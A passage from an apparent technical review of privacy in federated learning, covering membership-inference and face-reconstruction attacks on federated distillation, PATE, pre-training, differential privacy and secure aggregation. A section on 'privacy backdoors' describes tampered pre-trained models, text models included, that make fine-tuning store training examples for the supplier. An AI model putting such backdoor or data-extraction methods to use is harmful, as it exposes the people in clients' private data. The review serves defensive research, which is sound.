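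Shi and colleagues estimate this with two versions of LiRA, a standard attack that uses reference models. One version uses the other clients' models as references, which works when their class shares resemble the target client's. The other trains 32 student models as references, each to imitate the target client's predictions on a random selection of the other public images. The students learn the client's general behaviour but not its extra confidence on records it memorised, so if the client is far more confident on the scan than the students are, the scan was probably in the training set.

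With the second version, the attack on DS-FL with CIFAR-10 found 35.76% of members when the data was nearly even (α = 10), 29.28% at α = 1 and 12.89% at α = 0.1, while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members in each case. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to overconfidence. If most of a client's images are cats, its model gives "cat" a high probability for any cat photograph, so the ones it trained on no longer stand out. This protects the client's common classes, but the averages don't show how exposed its few images of rare classes are.

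Clients leak more when they share predictions on more public images or train longer on their own data. At α = 1, doubling the number of public images per round from 5,000 to 10,000 raised the share of members found from 29.28% to 32.01% and lowered the KL divergence of the estimated class shares from 0.10 to 0.07. In a separate test, training locally for six epochs instead of two raised the share of members found from 8.10% to 15.43%. The task matters even more. On Fashion-MNIST, which is easier to learn without memorising, the attack found fewer than 2% of DS-FL's members.

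These results contradict an early reason for confidence in the method. Chang and colleagues had reported that membership attacks on Cronus were only 57.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.9% for an attack on FedAvg and 50% for random guessing. But their attacker trained a student model on a client's predictions and then attacked the student, which had lost most of the memorised detail. Shi and colleagues compared the student with the client's own model on the suspected record, and found about a third of Cronus's members at α = 10.

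A client could refuse to predict on any public image that is also in its training set. Shi and colleagues tested two ways around this, estimating the missing prediction from a student model and asking about a slightly noisy copy of the image. With either method, the attack still found more than 4% of members. A client that skips only the images it holds also reveals to the server exactly which ones they are.

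### Reconstructing faces

An earlier attack recovered images. Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, had the server train its own model on the public images alone, so that it could compare that model's predictions with a client's. The attack then runs in two steps:

1. The server trains an inversion network on public images. The network takes the two models' predictions for an image and learns to produce the image itself.
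2. The server feeds this network the predictions that it would expect for a private photograph of a chosen person, with the client's model certain of the identity and the server's model much less so. The network outputs a face.

The attack was tested on three face datasets in which each class was one person. The private data was ordinary photographs of 200 people, and the public data included pictures of the same people masked, blurred or at a much younger age. The attack succeeded for a person if its output was closer to the average of their private photographs than to the average of anyone else's private photographs or of any person's public ones. Against FedMD with ten clients, it succeeded for 63.5% to 79.0% of the people. Against DS-FL, which has no public labels, it succeeded for 15.0% to 62.5%.

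The attack produces a typical face for the person that doesn't match any single photograph, and it relies on public pictures of the same people. A typical image of a class like "truck" would reveal very little, but when each class is one person, a typical image shows what that person looks like.

### What noise in training achieved

If a client trains its model with DP-SGD, the model's predictions have the same privacy guarantee. Shi and colleagues tested this on DS-FL with data split nearly evenly among clients (α = 10). They attacked in the second round, using the other clients' models as references, so the 15.76% in the first row is not comparable with the 35.76% above.

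| Noise relative to clipping length | ε | Accuracy (%) | Members found at 1% false alarms (%) | KL divergence of class shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 59.09 | 15.76 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | over 10,000 | 48.68 | 2.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | over 5,000 | 41.29 | 2.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | over 2,000 | 28.53 | 1.54 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.34 | 1.29 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the attack does little better than the 1% that guessing would achieve. But an ε of 231 guarantees practically no privacy, so the only evidence of safety is that this particular attack failed. It failed partly because the model, with 21.34% accuracy on ten classes, had learned very little from anyone's data.

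The second row is more encouraging in practice, but its privacy guarantee is even weaker. A small amount of noise removed most of the attack's success and lowered accuracy by about ten points. As in Carlini and colleagues' tests of DP-SGD, though, one attack's failure at such a large ε does not rule out a better attack.

The experiment doesn't prove that differential privacy must ruin federated distillation, either. Shi and colleagues clipped gradients to a length of 10. The noise grows in proportion to that length, while ε depends only on the ratio of the noise to the clipping length. If most gradients were much shorter than 10, tighter clipping would have given the same ε with less damage. The class-share column is also hard to interpret, because an attacker who assumed equal classes would already score about 0.05 at α = 10.

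Chang and colleagues had found a similar problem at a lower ε. With record-level protection at ε = 15.4, Cronus reached 81.5% to 85.8% accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, depending on the number of clients. A client training alone reached 87% and needed no noise because it shared nothing, so clients in that setting had no reason to join.

### Releasing only the result of a noisy vote

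FedMD's clients each release ten numbers per image for thousands of images in every round. A method called PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, releases far less. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, designed it for a single organisation that holds all the data:

1. The organisation splits its records into many separate parts and trains one model, a teacher, on each.
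2. For a public image, each teacher votes for one class.
3. The organisation adds random noise to each class's vote count and releases only the name of the class with the highest noisy count.
4. It trains a student on public images with these labels, and publishes only the student.

Each record affects one teacher, so changing it can move at most one vote from one class to another. Papernot and colleagues added Laplace noise with a scale of 20 votes to each class's vote count, which gives a privacy loss of ε = 0.1 per label. Once the student has its labels, people can query it without limit and with no further privacy loss, by the post-processing property.

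The privacy loss grows with the number of labels. For the 100 labels used on MNIST, simple addition gives ε = 10 and a tighter general formula gives 5.80. The tighter formula would give about 84 for labelling the 5,000 images of a single FedMD round. The student has to learn from few labels, so Papernot and colleagues used a technique that also learns from unlabelled public images.

They lowered the total further by counting less privacy loss when the teachers agreed. If 240 of 250 teachers vote for the same class, no single record could plausibly change the result, so releasing it adds almost nothing to the total. With this accounting, the student reached 98.00% on MNIST at ε = 2.04 and 90.66% on SVHN, with 1,000 labels, at ε = 8.19. These ε values depend on the private votes, so publishing them also leaks a little private information.

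In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) dealt with that leak by adding noise to the published ε, which increased ε by less than half. They also switched to Gaussian noise for the teachers' votes, because it produces fewer extreme values, and had the organisation answer only when a noisy check showed strong agreement among the teachers. Answering questions that divide the teachers adds the most to ε, and the answers tend to be wrong, so skipping these questions improves privacy and accuracy. The method reached ε below 1 on a task with 150 kinds of written character, some of them rare or mislabelled.

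Clients in a federation are well suited to be the teachers. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that training many teachers takes a lot of computation, but clients train their own models anyway. The privacy guarantee would also cover a client's whole dataset, since that dataset determines only one vote per image.

However, the vote needs many clients. With ten classes and noise of scale 20, the released label is right only about 16% of the time even if ten hospitals all vote for the correct class, compared with 10% for random guessing. If 250 clients agree, the noise almost never changes the result.

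It also needs clients that can recognise most classes, which uneven data prevents. Suppose 250 clients each hold two of the ten classes, so that about 50 can recognise trucks. If the other 200 spread their votes evenly over the remaining classes, each of those gets about 22 votes, and "truck" wins the noisy count only about a third of the time. Real votes would be less evenly spread, because clients that have cars but no trucks would vote for "car", and "car" might win. Checking for agreement would avoid releasing many of these wrong labels, but the student would then learn little about trucks.

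PATE's guarantee protects against people who see the student model, but it assumes that whoever adds the noise can see each teacher's vote. An honest-but-curious server in that role could run the same attacks on the votes as on FedMD's predictions, though with only the top class to work from. As with FedKT-CSD, clients could prevent this by adding the noise themselves before secure aggregation.

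## Starting from a model pre-trained on public data

Public data can also help before the first round. The server trains a model on it, or downloads one that someone else has trained, and sends that to the clients instead of random weights. FedAvg then fine-tunes the model by continuing to train it on the clients' own data. Clients share no examples or predictions, and the rounds stay the same. According to *FedSQ* (2026), starting from a pre-trained model is now common practice, and image models are usually pre-trained on ImageNet.

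### Why the starting point matters

In an image classifier, the early layers detect edges and textures, which look much the same in photographs of cats and of trucks. The last layers combine these features into classes, so updates from clients with different classes conflict most there. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2022) measured this in *TCT* on CIFAR-10, with ten clients that held two classes each. FedAvg from random weights reached 56.9% accuracy, and training on the pooled data reached 91.9%. When they froze the rest of the FedAvg network and retrained only its last layer on the pooled data, accuracy rose to 77.9%. The early layers had therefore learned useful features despite the uneven data, and much of the lost accuracy was due to the last layer.

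A pre-trained model starts with good early layers, so it has less to learn during the federated rounds. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) found that averaging client models degrades the network's features a little at each layer, and that the damage builds up with depth. The damage was smaller when the network started from ImageNet weights.

### Fifteen algorithms from two starting points

In *Where to Begin?*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared starting from random weights with starting from a pre-trained model. They tested 15 federated algorithms, combining five ways of training on the clients with three ways of updating the server's model. The data were CIFAR-10 divided with α = 0.1, handwritten characters grouped by writer, Stack Overflow posts, and Reddit comments. The pre-trained image models had been trained on ImageNet and the pre-trained language models on public text.

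Pre-training raised accuracy by up to 40% and shrank the gap between even and uneven data. It also brought the algorithms' results closer together, with those designed to correct drift losing most of their advantage. It mattered more whether the server used Adam, an optimiser that sets the step size separately for each weight. Clients could also train for more epochs per round without lowering the final accuracy, which they couldn't do from random weights. Most earlier studies had started from random weights, so the gains they reported for new algorithms may be much smaller in practice.

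Nguyen, Wang and colleagues then looked for the reason. When training started from random weights, the clients' updates were almost at right angles. If 100 clients send equally long updates at right angles, the average is only a tenth as long as each update, so most of the clients' work is lost. When training started from a pre-trained model, the updates pointed in more similar directions.

The error also curved less sharply around the pre-trained weights. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures the curvature in the direction where it is greatest.

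| Dataset | Top eigenvalue, random start | Top eigenvalue, pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,843 | 662 |
| Handwritten characters | 356 | 26 |
| Stack Overflow | 185 | 151 |
| Reddit | 1,310 | 647 |

Curvature affects how quickly clients drift. As a client moves away from the weights the server sent, its gradient changes by at most roughly the curvature times the distance moved, so on a flatter surface, later local steps stay closer to what pooled training would have done. But the eigenvalues describe the curvature only at the starting point, and the small difference on Stack Overflow suggests that curvature is not the whole explanation.

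Convergence theory offers another partial explanation. For FedAvg with m clients taking K local steps in each of R rounds, a standard bound on the remaining squared gradient is of order

√F / √(RKm) + (Fζ / R)^(2/3),

where F is the gap between the starting error and the best possible error, and ζ measures how much the clients' data differ. F multiplies ζ, so a start with half the gap offsets twice the unevenness. But a pre-trained model does not always start with a lower error. On CIFAR-10, one of the pre-trained networks began at 2.71 and the randomly initialised one at 1.90, yet the pre-trained network still learned faster.

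### Where uneven data still hurts

Yu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about plain FedAvg. They started ResNet-18 from ImageNet weights and divided the data among ten clients.

| Division | FedAvg, random start (%) | FedAvg, pre-trained (%) | Pooled, random start (%) | Pooled, pre-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes each | 56.86 | 64.73 | 91.90 | 95.13 |
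| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 82.60 | 84.25 | 91.90 | 95.13 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.01 | 54.22 | 63.81 | 73.61 | 80.65 |

Pre-training helped FedAvg in every row, but it also helped pooled training. With two classes per client, the gap between the two methods narrowed only from 35 points to 30, and at α = 0.1 it widened slightly, from 9.3 points to 10.9.

The same ImageNet weights can support higher accuracy. *TCT* replaces the network with a linear approximation around its current weights, which turns training into linear regression, a problem where every local minimum is a global one. The clients then solve it together using SCAFFOLD. This reached 92.97% accuracy with two classes per client.

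Zhao and colleagues had seen a more extreme failure in 2018, when their pre-trained network lost accuracy after further training on clients that each held only one class. The same experiment on spoken keywords ended at 63.58% accuracy, better than FedAvg from random weights (40.82%) but far below pooled training (84.46%). Pre-training can't stop a client that sees only one class from learning to predict that class for every input.

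The disagreement with Nguyen, Wang and colleagues is probably due to differences in experimental settings. They tuned the learning rates separately for each starting point and favoured Adam at the server, while Yu and colleagues averaged the models directly after five local epochs and gave clients fewer classes. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters most.

Newer results fall between the two. In *FedLWS* (2025), FedAvg from a pre-trained ResNet-20 reached 91.30% on CIFAR-10 at α = 1 and 86.74% at α = 0.1. The paper's own method, which shrinks the averaged weights slightly after each round, added less than 0.3 points. *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025) reports that pre-training improved FedAvg by around 8% in one setting, helped most when the data was strongly uneven, and left clients' models more alike after local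 training. *Initialization Is Critical* (2026) describes the same effect in electricity demand forecasting, where pre-training on public demand data made clients' early updates more consistent.

In their 2026 review, Nguyen and colleagues still call the choice between simple and pre-trained starting weights an open question. They worry that a model pre-trained on very different data will introduce biases. *Where to Begin?* lists the same limitation, since public data may not represent all users.

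### Fitting the last layer first

If clients' models differ mainly in the last layer, that layer can be set before any other training. *Guiding The Last Layer in Federated Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Legate, Bernier and colleagues, 2023) does this by having each client run its images through the pre-trained network and add up the resulting features for each class. The server combines the sums into one average per class and uses these averages as the last layer, so the model assigns an image to the class whose average is most similar to the image's features. As with FedKT-CSD's totals, how unevenly the data is split across clients does not affect these averages. The clients then do ordinary federated fine-tuning.

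With 100 clients and α = 0.1, a small network on CIFAR-10 reached 67.8% accuracy from random weights, 85.4% with pre-training, and 87.2% when the clients fitted the last layer first. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the class averages alone, with no training, reached 71.8%, compared with 64.5% for federated fine-tuning. The class averages required 42 MB of traffic and fine-tuning required 160 GB.

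However, the sums can leak private information. A client with no examples of a class sends zeros for it, and a client with one example sends that example's features. Legate and colleagues note that the method is compatible with secure aggregation, but if a class has only one example across all clients, the total would still expose that example, as with FedKT-CSD.

### Making differential privacy affordable

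Pre-training also reduces the noise needed for differential privacy, because clients can train fewer weights for fewer steps. The last layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 has only 5,130 of the network's 11 million weights. If clients train only that layer, the noise vector is more than 40 times shorter. But freezing the other layers lowered the accuracy of pre-trained FedAvg from 84.25% to 75.16% in one of Yu and colleagues' tests without noise.

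The benefit can be large on ImageNet. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022, later updated) cites 39.2% accuracy for private training from scratch at ε = 8, and a newer result of only 39.39%. The best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone reached at least 86.7%. With pre-training on four billion web images, private fine-tuning reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

Those are older figures for images, and recent work on language models is more mixed. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then asked it to write articles on given topics and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported. To keep public and private data apart, they tested it on articles written after GPT-J's pre-training data ended.

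| Model | Supported claims, AI topics (%) | Supported claims, science topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning gave. On AI topics, which could hardly have appeared in GPT-J's pre-training data, the model fine-tuned at ε = 8 was no better than the original. The differences are small, and the one between ε = 16 and no noise on AI topics was not statistically significant, but human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. The model kept facts it had learned in pre-training, but it learned new facts only if they appeared several times in the private data. Under stricter privacy, even frequent repetition wasn't enough. Pre-training therefore keeps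 the performance loss from privacy small mainly for tasks that the public data already covers, which may not include diagnosing a hospital's rare diseases.

### When the public data already covers the task

Tramèr and colleagues raise the same objection to the usual benchmarks. Every class in CIFAR-10 has an identical class in ImageNet, so a model pre-trained on ImageNet can already recognise cats and trucks. Private fine-tuning only has to adapt it to smaller, blurrier pictures.

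The same problem affects the federated results that transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. A client with only cat images benefits because the starting model learned about trucks from a million public photographs. Pre-training is therefore a much larger version of the shared dataset that Zhao and colleagues sent to every client. The benefit should be smaller when no public dataset contains the missing class. Tramèr and colleagues cite a large image model trained on web data that, without fine-tuning, scored 59.6% on a set of medical images, barely better than guessing.

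Some of the benefit of pre-training carries over to unfamiliar images. In Legate and colleagues' tests, pre-training on ImageNet raised accuracy on satellite photographs of land use from 85.8% to 95.6%, although these look little like ImageNet's everyday objects. The edges and textures that the early layers detect are useful there too. Tramèr and colleagues want benchmarks closer to real private data, such as the MIMIC hospital records, and Ramesh and colleagues' experiment partly provides this by separating data by date.

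### Who protects the people in the public data

*Initialization Is Critical* gives the standard argument for pre-training, that it adds no privacy risk before federated training because it doesn't need access to the clients' data. This is true of the clients' data, but the argument doesn't cover the privacy of the people in the public data.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that much of the data on the web is still privacy-sensitive, even though anyone can read it. A researcher may post a phone number so that readers of a paper can call, and a third party may upload someone else's photographs. Large models can memorise such data and repeat it. Even ImageNet, which researchers have studied for years, contains images of children and nudity. The creators of TinyImages, a collection of 80 million web images, withdrew it on privacy grounds.

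Tramèr and colleagues mainly object to the word "private". Differential privacy in fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning data, so a model that its owner advertises as privacy-preserving may still reveal someone's details from the pre-training data. The owner would then have to explain that those details came from data it hadn't considered worth protecting. They fear that such cases would damage trust in other uses of differential privacy, such as in a census.

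One reply is that all machine learning on web data has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues accept that much of their criticism applies more widely, but say it matters more when developers promise privacy. Another reply is that a federation adds little to the harm by starting from weights that anyone can already download, just as it adds little by using public examples. This second argument does not apply to a company that pre-trains on photographs its users uploaded.

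They also point out that the best pre-trained models are too large for phones. MobileBERT, a language model designed for phones, has about 25 million weights, and the models in the private fine-tuning studies they discuss were 100 to 10,000 times larger. Users who have to send their messages to a cloud service to use such a model lose control of those messages, even though the training data has formal privacy protection. Developers have since put much more effort into small models that run on devices, which weakens this objection.

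### Finding pre-training records through the fine-tuned model

Traces of individual pre-training records can survive fine-tuning. Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, with an attacker who can only query the fine-tuned model. The attack is difficult because the new task may not include the record's class, but a memorised record still affects the model's answers for other classes. For example, fine-tuned models with no "dugong" class were more confident that a particular picture of a dugong, a sea mammal, showed an elephant or a platypus when that picture had been in the pre-training set.

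The attack trains many copies of the whole pipeline, half with the record in the pre-training set and half without. It then trains a small classifier that uses the copies' answers to tell the two groups apart, and applies that classifier to the real model's answers. The table gives the share of pre-training members the attack found while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

| Pre-training data and new task | What fine-tuning changed | Members found (%) |
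|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, then 101 kinds of object | last layer | 41.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, then 101 kinds of object | last three blocks of layers | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-100, then its 20 broad groups | last layer | 16.1 |
| CIFAR-100, then its 20 broad groups | last layer, with DP at ε = 1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | last layer | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | last layer, with DP at ε = 1 | 6.6 |
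| CIFAR-100, then breeds of cat and dog | all layers | 2.6 |
| Wikipedia text, then topics of encyclopedia entries | last third of the weights | 8.8 |

Fine-tuning with differential privacy (DP) reduced the leak only a little, and Abascal and colleagues attribute the reduction to the models' lower accuracy on the new task. Training more layers reduced the leak more, and so did fine-tuning on a task that had little in common with the old one. But pre-training is most useful under DP when the two tasks are similar and there are few weights to train.

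Most of these tests favoured the attacker, which knew the training method and the kind of data used in both stages, and could pre-train 128 models. Nobody could do that for a model trained on billions of images, which is also likely to memorise a smaller share of them. The Wikipedia test used a published language model and no new pre-training, so its 8.8% is better evidence about real attacks. Clients in a federation don't need this attack, because they receive the pre-trained weights and can attack them directly. A direct attack on the pre-trained CIFAR-100 models found 22.9% of members.

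A record that appears in both datasets is a more serious problem. Abascal and colleagues put about 1,000 images in both the pre-training set and the fine-tuning set, and fine-tuned with DP at ε = 1. Under that guarantee, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members should correctly flag at most 2.7% of members, but their attack flagged 12.6%. At ε = 0.5, the limit was 1.7% and the attack flagged 8.5%.

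The guarantee still holds mathematically, but it only compares two fine-tuning runs that start from the same weights and differ in one record. If that record also shaped the starting weights, removing the person changes both pre-training and fine-tuning, and the guarantee covers only fine-tuning. Such overlap is likely when the pre-training set is a large part of the web. A patient whose photograph appears both in an online medical journal and in a hospital's private records has less protection than the hospital's ε implies, and the hospital usually has no way to check for this overlap.

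### Starting models designed to leak

The starting model can also threaten the clients' data. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows that someone who supplies a pre-trained model can alter its weights so that ordinary fine-tuning stores individual training examples in the finished model, where the supplier can later read them. The altered model still works for the victim's task, so the victim has no obvious reason to suspect it.

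Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from fine-tuned image and text models. An attacker who could only query the finished model could still tell with 100% accuracy whether a given record had been in the training data. They also describe a paper from the same year by Wen and colleagues, whose altered models make membership inference easier. That attack reveals less but is easier to carry out, because the attacker never needs to see the finished weights.

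Earlier attacks of this kind on federated learning required a malicious server that read the clients' updates. Here the attacker tampers with the model once, before training begins, and does not need to take part in the federation. An honest server that downloads the tampered model passes it to every client. In both of Feng and Tramèr's data-stealing experiments, a single owner fine-tuned the whole model, so it is unclear how well the stored examples would survive averaging over many clients.

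Differential privacy limits how much this attack can leak, whatever the starting weights are. The limit weakens as ε grows, and at ε = 8 it rules out almost nothing. Many developers have accepted large values of ε because they assumed that real attacks leak far less than the limit allows. But Feng and Tramèr measured a leak close to the limit when the starting model had been tampered with.

### Safer starting points

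One remedy is to pre-train only on data that is safe to use. Tramèr and colleagues suggest carefully edited sources such as Wikipedia, or data whose owners have consented. They say consent has to be specific because someone who agrees to share data "to help improve this product" may expect the developer to see it but not the other users. However, much of the benefit of pre-training seems to come from huge uncurated collections, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a small, clean collection could replace them. A federation with a narrow task may need less data. In experiments by Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, a language model pre-trained only on Wikipedia text did better on Reddit comments than one that started from random weights.

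Another remedy is to apply differential privacy to pre-training itself. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with one billion weights, trained entirely under DP on the same 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) as an earlier Google model. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. To keep the noise small relative to the signal, each training step averaged over about 518,000 sequences. The team tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued them correctly. They found no memorised passages, whereas every version of the model family trained without DP had some.

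Training VaultGemma with DP made it much less capable. It answered 51.8% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 71.3% for a similar-sized model trained without DP and 51.1% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On trivia questions, the three models scored 11.2%, 39.8% and 6.0%, respectively. The VaultGemma team estimates that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. Ramesh and colleagues also found that VaultGemma made more false claims than related models trained without DP, and that DP reduced accuracy more in pre-training than in fine-tuning.

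The ε ≤ 2 guarantee also covers only one copy of a document, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. By simple addition, someone whose document appears seven times has ε = 14, which is no meaningful protection, though most documents appeared fewer than three times. Facts about one person that appear on many different web pages get similarly weak protection.

Even so, this approach limits the privacy loss for records that appear in both datasets. If pre-training has ε = 2 and fine-tuning has ε = 1, a record that appears once in each has ε = 3 in total. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can then find at most about 20% of members, where previously there was no limit. None of these experiments tested how much a model as weak as VaultGemma would help clients with uneven data.

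Clean data and private pre-training don't protect the clients from a tampered model. To guard against tampering, the server can pre-train the model itself, or download it from a publisher it trusts and check that the file matches the publisher's release. This check can't show that the publisher was honest. Nor can anyone confirm a claim of differential privacy by examining the weights, because differential privacy is a property of the training process.

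## Differential privacy and secure aggregation in federated training

With most of the remedies so far, clients still send the server an update in each training round, even after receiving shared examples or a pre-trained model, and an update can reveal the data behind it. Differential privacy (DP) adds noise to limit what anyone can learn from the result about a single client or example. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. A federation can use either one alone, but secure aggregation doesn't limit what the sum reveals, and DP doesn't hide individual updates from the server if the server adds the noise.

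### Adding noise to hide a client

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, changed FedAvg to give client-level DP. They were training models to predict the next word on a phone keyboard. One round of their algorithm, DP-FedAvg, goes like this:

1. The server picks each client independently with probability q, so the number taking part varies.
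2. Each chosen client trains the current model on its own data and computes its update.
3. The client clips the update to a maximum length C. If the update is longer than C, the client scales it down to length C, and otherwise leaves it alone.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every number in the sum.
5. It divides the noisy sum by the expected number of participants and adds the result to the model.
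6. A program called a privacy accountant works out the total ε so far.

Clipping is necessary because nothing else limits the length of a neural network's update. After clipping to length C, one client can change the sum by at most C, so noise of about that size can hide the change. The protection depends on the noise multiplier z, not on C, but C affects accuracy because a small C distorts many updates and a large C requires more noise.

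If every client took part in a single round with z = 1, ε would be about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. Random sampling lowers ε because an observer doesn't know whether a given client took part. McMahan and colleagues calculated ε for z = 1 and several federation sizes, with δ slightly below one divided by the number of clients.

| Clients in total | Average number per round | ε after 1,000 rounds | ε after 100,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds |
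|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.07 | 2.21 | 7.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.28 | 2.44 | 8.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 3.06 | 32.38 | 187.01 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Using more participants per round reduces the noise in the average, but if the population stays the same size, each client takes part more often and ε rises. A federation therefore needs a very large population to keep both the noise and ε small.

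McMahan and colleagues tested training with added noise on a public dataset with 763,430 users. Without noise and with 100 users per round, the model's first guess at the next word was right 17.62% of the time. With noise and about 5,000 users per round, it was right 17.49% of the time, at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹. Drawing 5,000 users per round from 100 million would have given ε = 1.2. With 1,250 users per round from the original dataset, ε fell to 2.0 and accuracy to 16.33%. Matching the model trained without noise took about 60 times as much computation. McMahan and colleagues concluded that, with enough users, privacy requires more computation but does not lower accuracy.

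FedAvg suits differentially private training better than sending one gradient per round. Its updates are larger relative to the noise, and it needs fewer rounds, so the privacy loss is smaller.

### Adding noise to hide a record

For record-level DP, clients can use DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed for a single owner of data. In the federated version that Xu and colleagues describe, each client runs it on its own records:

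1. The client picks a random batch of its records.
2. It computes the gradient for each record separately and clips each one to length C.
3. It averages the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise, and takes a training step with the result.
4. After a set number of steps, it sends the server its update.

The update has the same privacy guarantee as the noisy steps that produced it, by the post-processing property. A hospital therefore doesn't have to trust the server to protect its patients' records, and each hospital can choose its own ε.

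In Xu and colleagues' formula, the variance of the noise grows with the product of the number of local steps and the number of rounds the client joins. Extra local steps therefore weaken privacy unless the noise increases, even though the server never sees those steps. The variance falls with the square of the batch size, so a clinic with 500 records that samples the same fraction as a hospital with 5,000 needs noise with ten times the standard deviation to get the same ε.

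Xu and colleagues propose selecting clients with looser privacy limits more often, and report up to 10% higher accuracy on CIFAR-10. But this gives patients who asked for stronger protection less influence on the model.

DP-SGD also needs more computation than ordinary training because it computes a gradient for each record instead of one for the whole batch. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a good implementation runs about 1.5 times slower than ordinary SGD and uses more memory.

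### Keeping count of the privacy loss

Adding up the ε of each step greatly overstates the total privacy loss. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, training takes 10,000 steps, each on a random 1% of the records, with a noise multiplier of 4. At δ = 0.00001, simple addition would give an ε of more than 200, the older strong composition theorem gives 9.34, and their method gives 1.26.

Their method, the moments accountant, treats the privacy loss of each step as a random quantity, defined as the logarithm of how much more likely the observed result is with a particular record than without it. In some steps the noise makes the record look present and in others absent, so the losses partly cancel. Simple addition ignores this and assumes the worst case at every step. The accountant instead adds up the moments of the privacy loss, which describe its distribution, over all the steps and converts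 the total into ε. As a result, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

*Lap2* (2026) notes that the privacy loss of a step scales with the square of the sampling rate, so halving the rate cuts that loss to about a quarter.

Researchers have since developed other accountants, and the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* points out that none is best in every case. When the total ε is very small, the older strong composition theorem can give a lower figure than the moments accountant. A better accountant gives a tighter bound on the privacy loss of the same training run but doesn't make the run more private. Two papers that report ε = 4 with different accountants may therefore have used very different amounts of noise.

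These calculations also assume that the server samples clients at random, but phones take part when they are free and connected, which the server can't control. Another approach correlates the noise across rounds, so that each round's noise cancels part of what earlier rounds added. Its privacy guarantee doesn't have to rely on random sampling. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) shows that this can give better results than adding independent noise in each round.

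### Who adds the noise

In DP-FedAvg the server adds the noise, so it could read every clipped update first. This approach, called central DP, protects clients from everyone except the server. Clients that don't trust the server can use local DP, where each client adds enough noise to hide its update before sending it.

Local DP needs much more total noise than adding noise at a trusted server. If each of n clients adds independent noise with standard deviation zC, the noise in the sum has standard deviation zC√n, because the noises partly cancel. A trusted server would add noise with standard deviation of only zC. With 10,000 clients, local DP therefore puts 100 times as much noise in the average.

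Distributed DP avoids most of this loss. Each client adds only a small share of the noise, with standard deviation zC/√n, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation zC. One share is too small to protect an update on its own, so the clients use secure aggregation to let the server see only the noisy sum.

| | Local DP | Central DP | Distributed DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds the noise | each client, enough for itself | the server | all clients, a share each |
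| What the server sees | each noisy update | each exact update | the noisy sum |
| Whom a client trusts | nobody | the server | the cryptography, and enough of the other clients |
| Noise in the average of n updates | zC/√n | zC/n | zC/n |

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) also notes that distributed DP gives more accurate results than local DP for the same ε but depends on stronger assumptions. One is that other clients add their shares of the noise and keep them secret. If half of them drop out or tell the server what they added, the remaining noise has only 71% of the planned standard deviation.

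There is also a technical obstacle, because secure aggregation adds whole numbers and Gaussian noise includes fractions. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, solved this by having clients round their updates at random (42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise) and add noise from a whole-number version of the Gaussian. The sum of these noises doesn't follow exactly the same distribution, but they proved that the difference is tiny. With 16 bits per number, the method came close to the accuracy of central DP in tests on handwritten characters and Stack Overflow posts.

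### Why ten hospitals can't hide like ten thousand phones

The noise in the average has standard deviation zC/n for every weight of the model. For a model with d weights, that gives noise with a total length of about

zC√d / n.

Clipped updates have length at most C, so their average does too. The table gives the length of the noise for a model with a million weights and z = C = 1, so the average update has length at most 1.

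| Clients per round | Noise with central or distributed DP | Noise with local DP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 316 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

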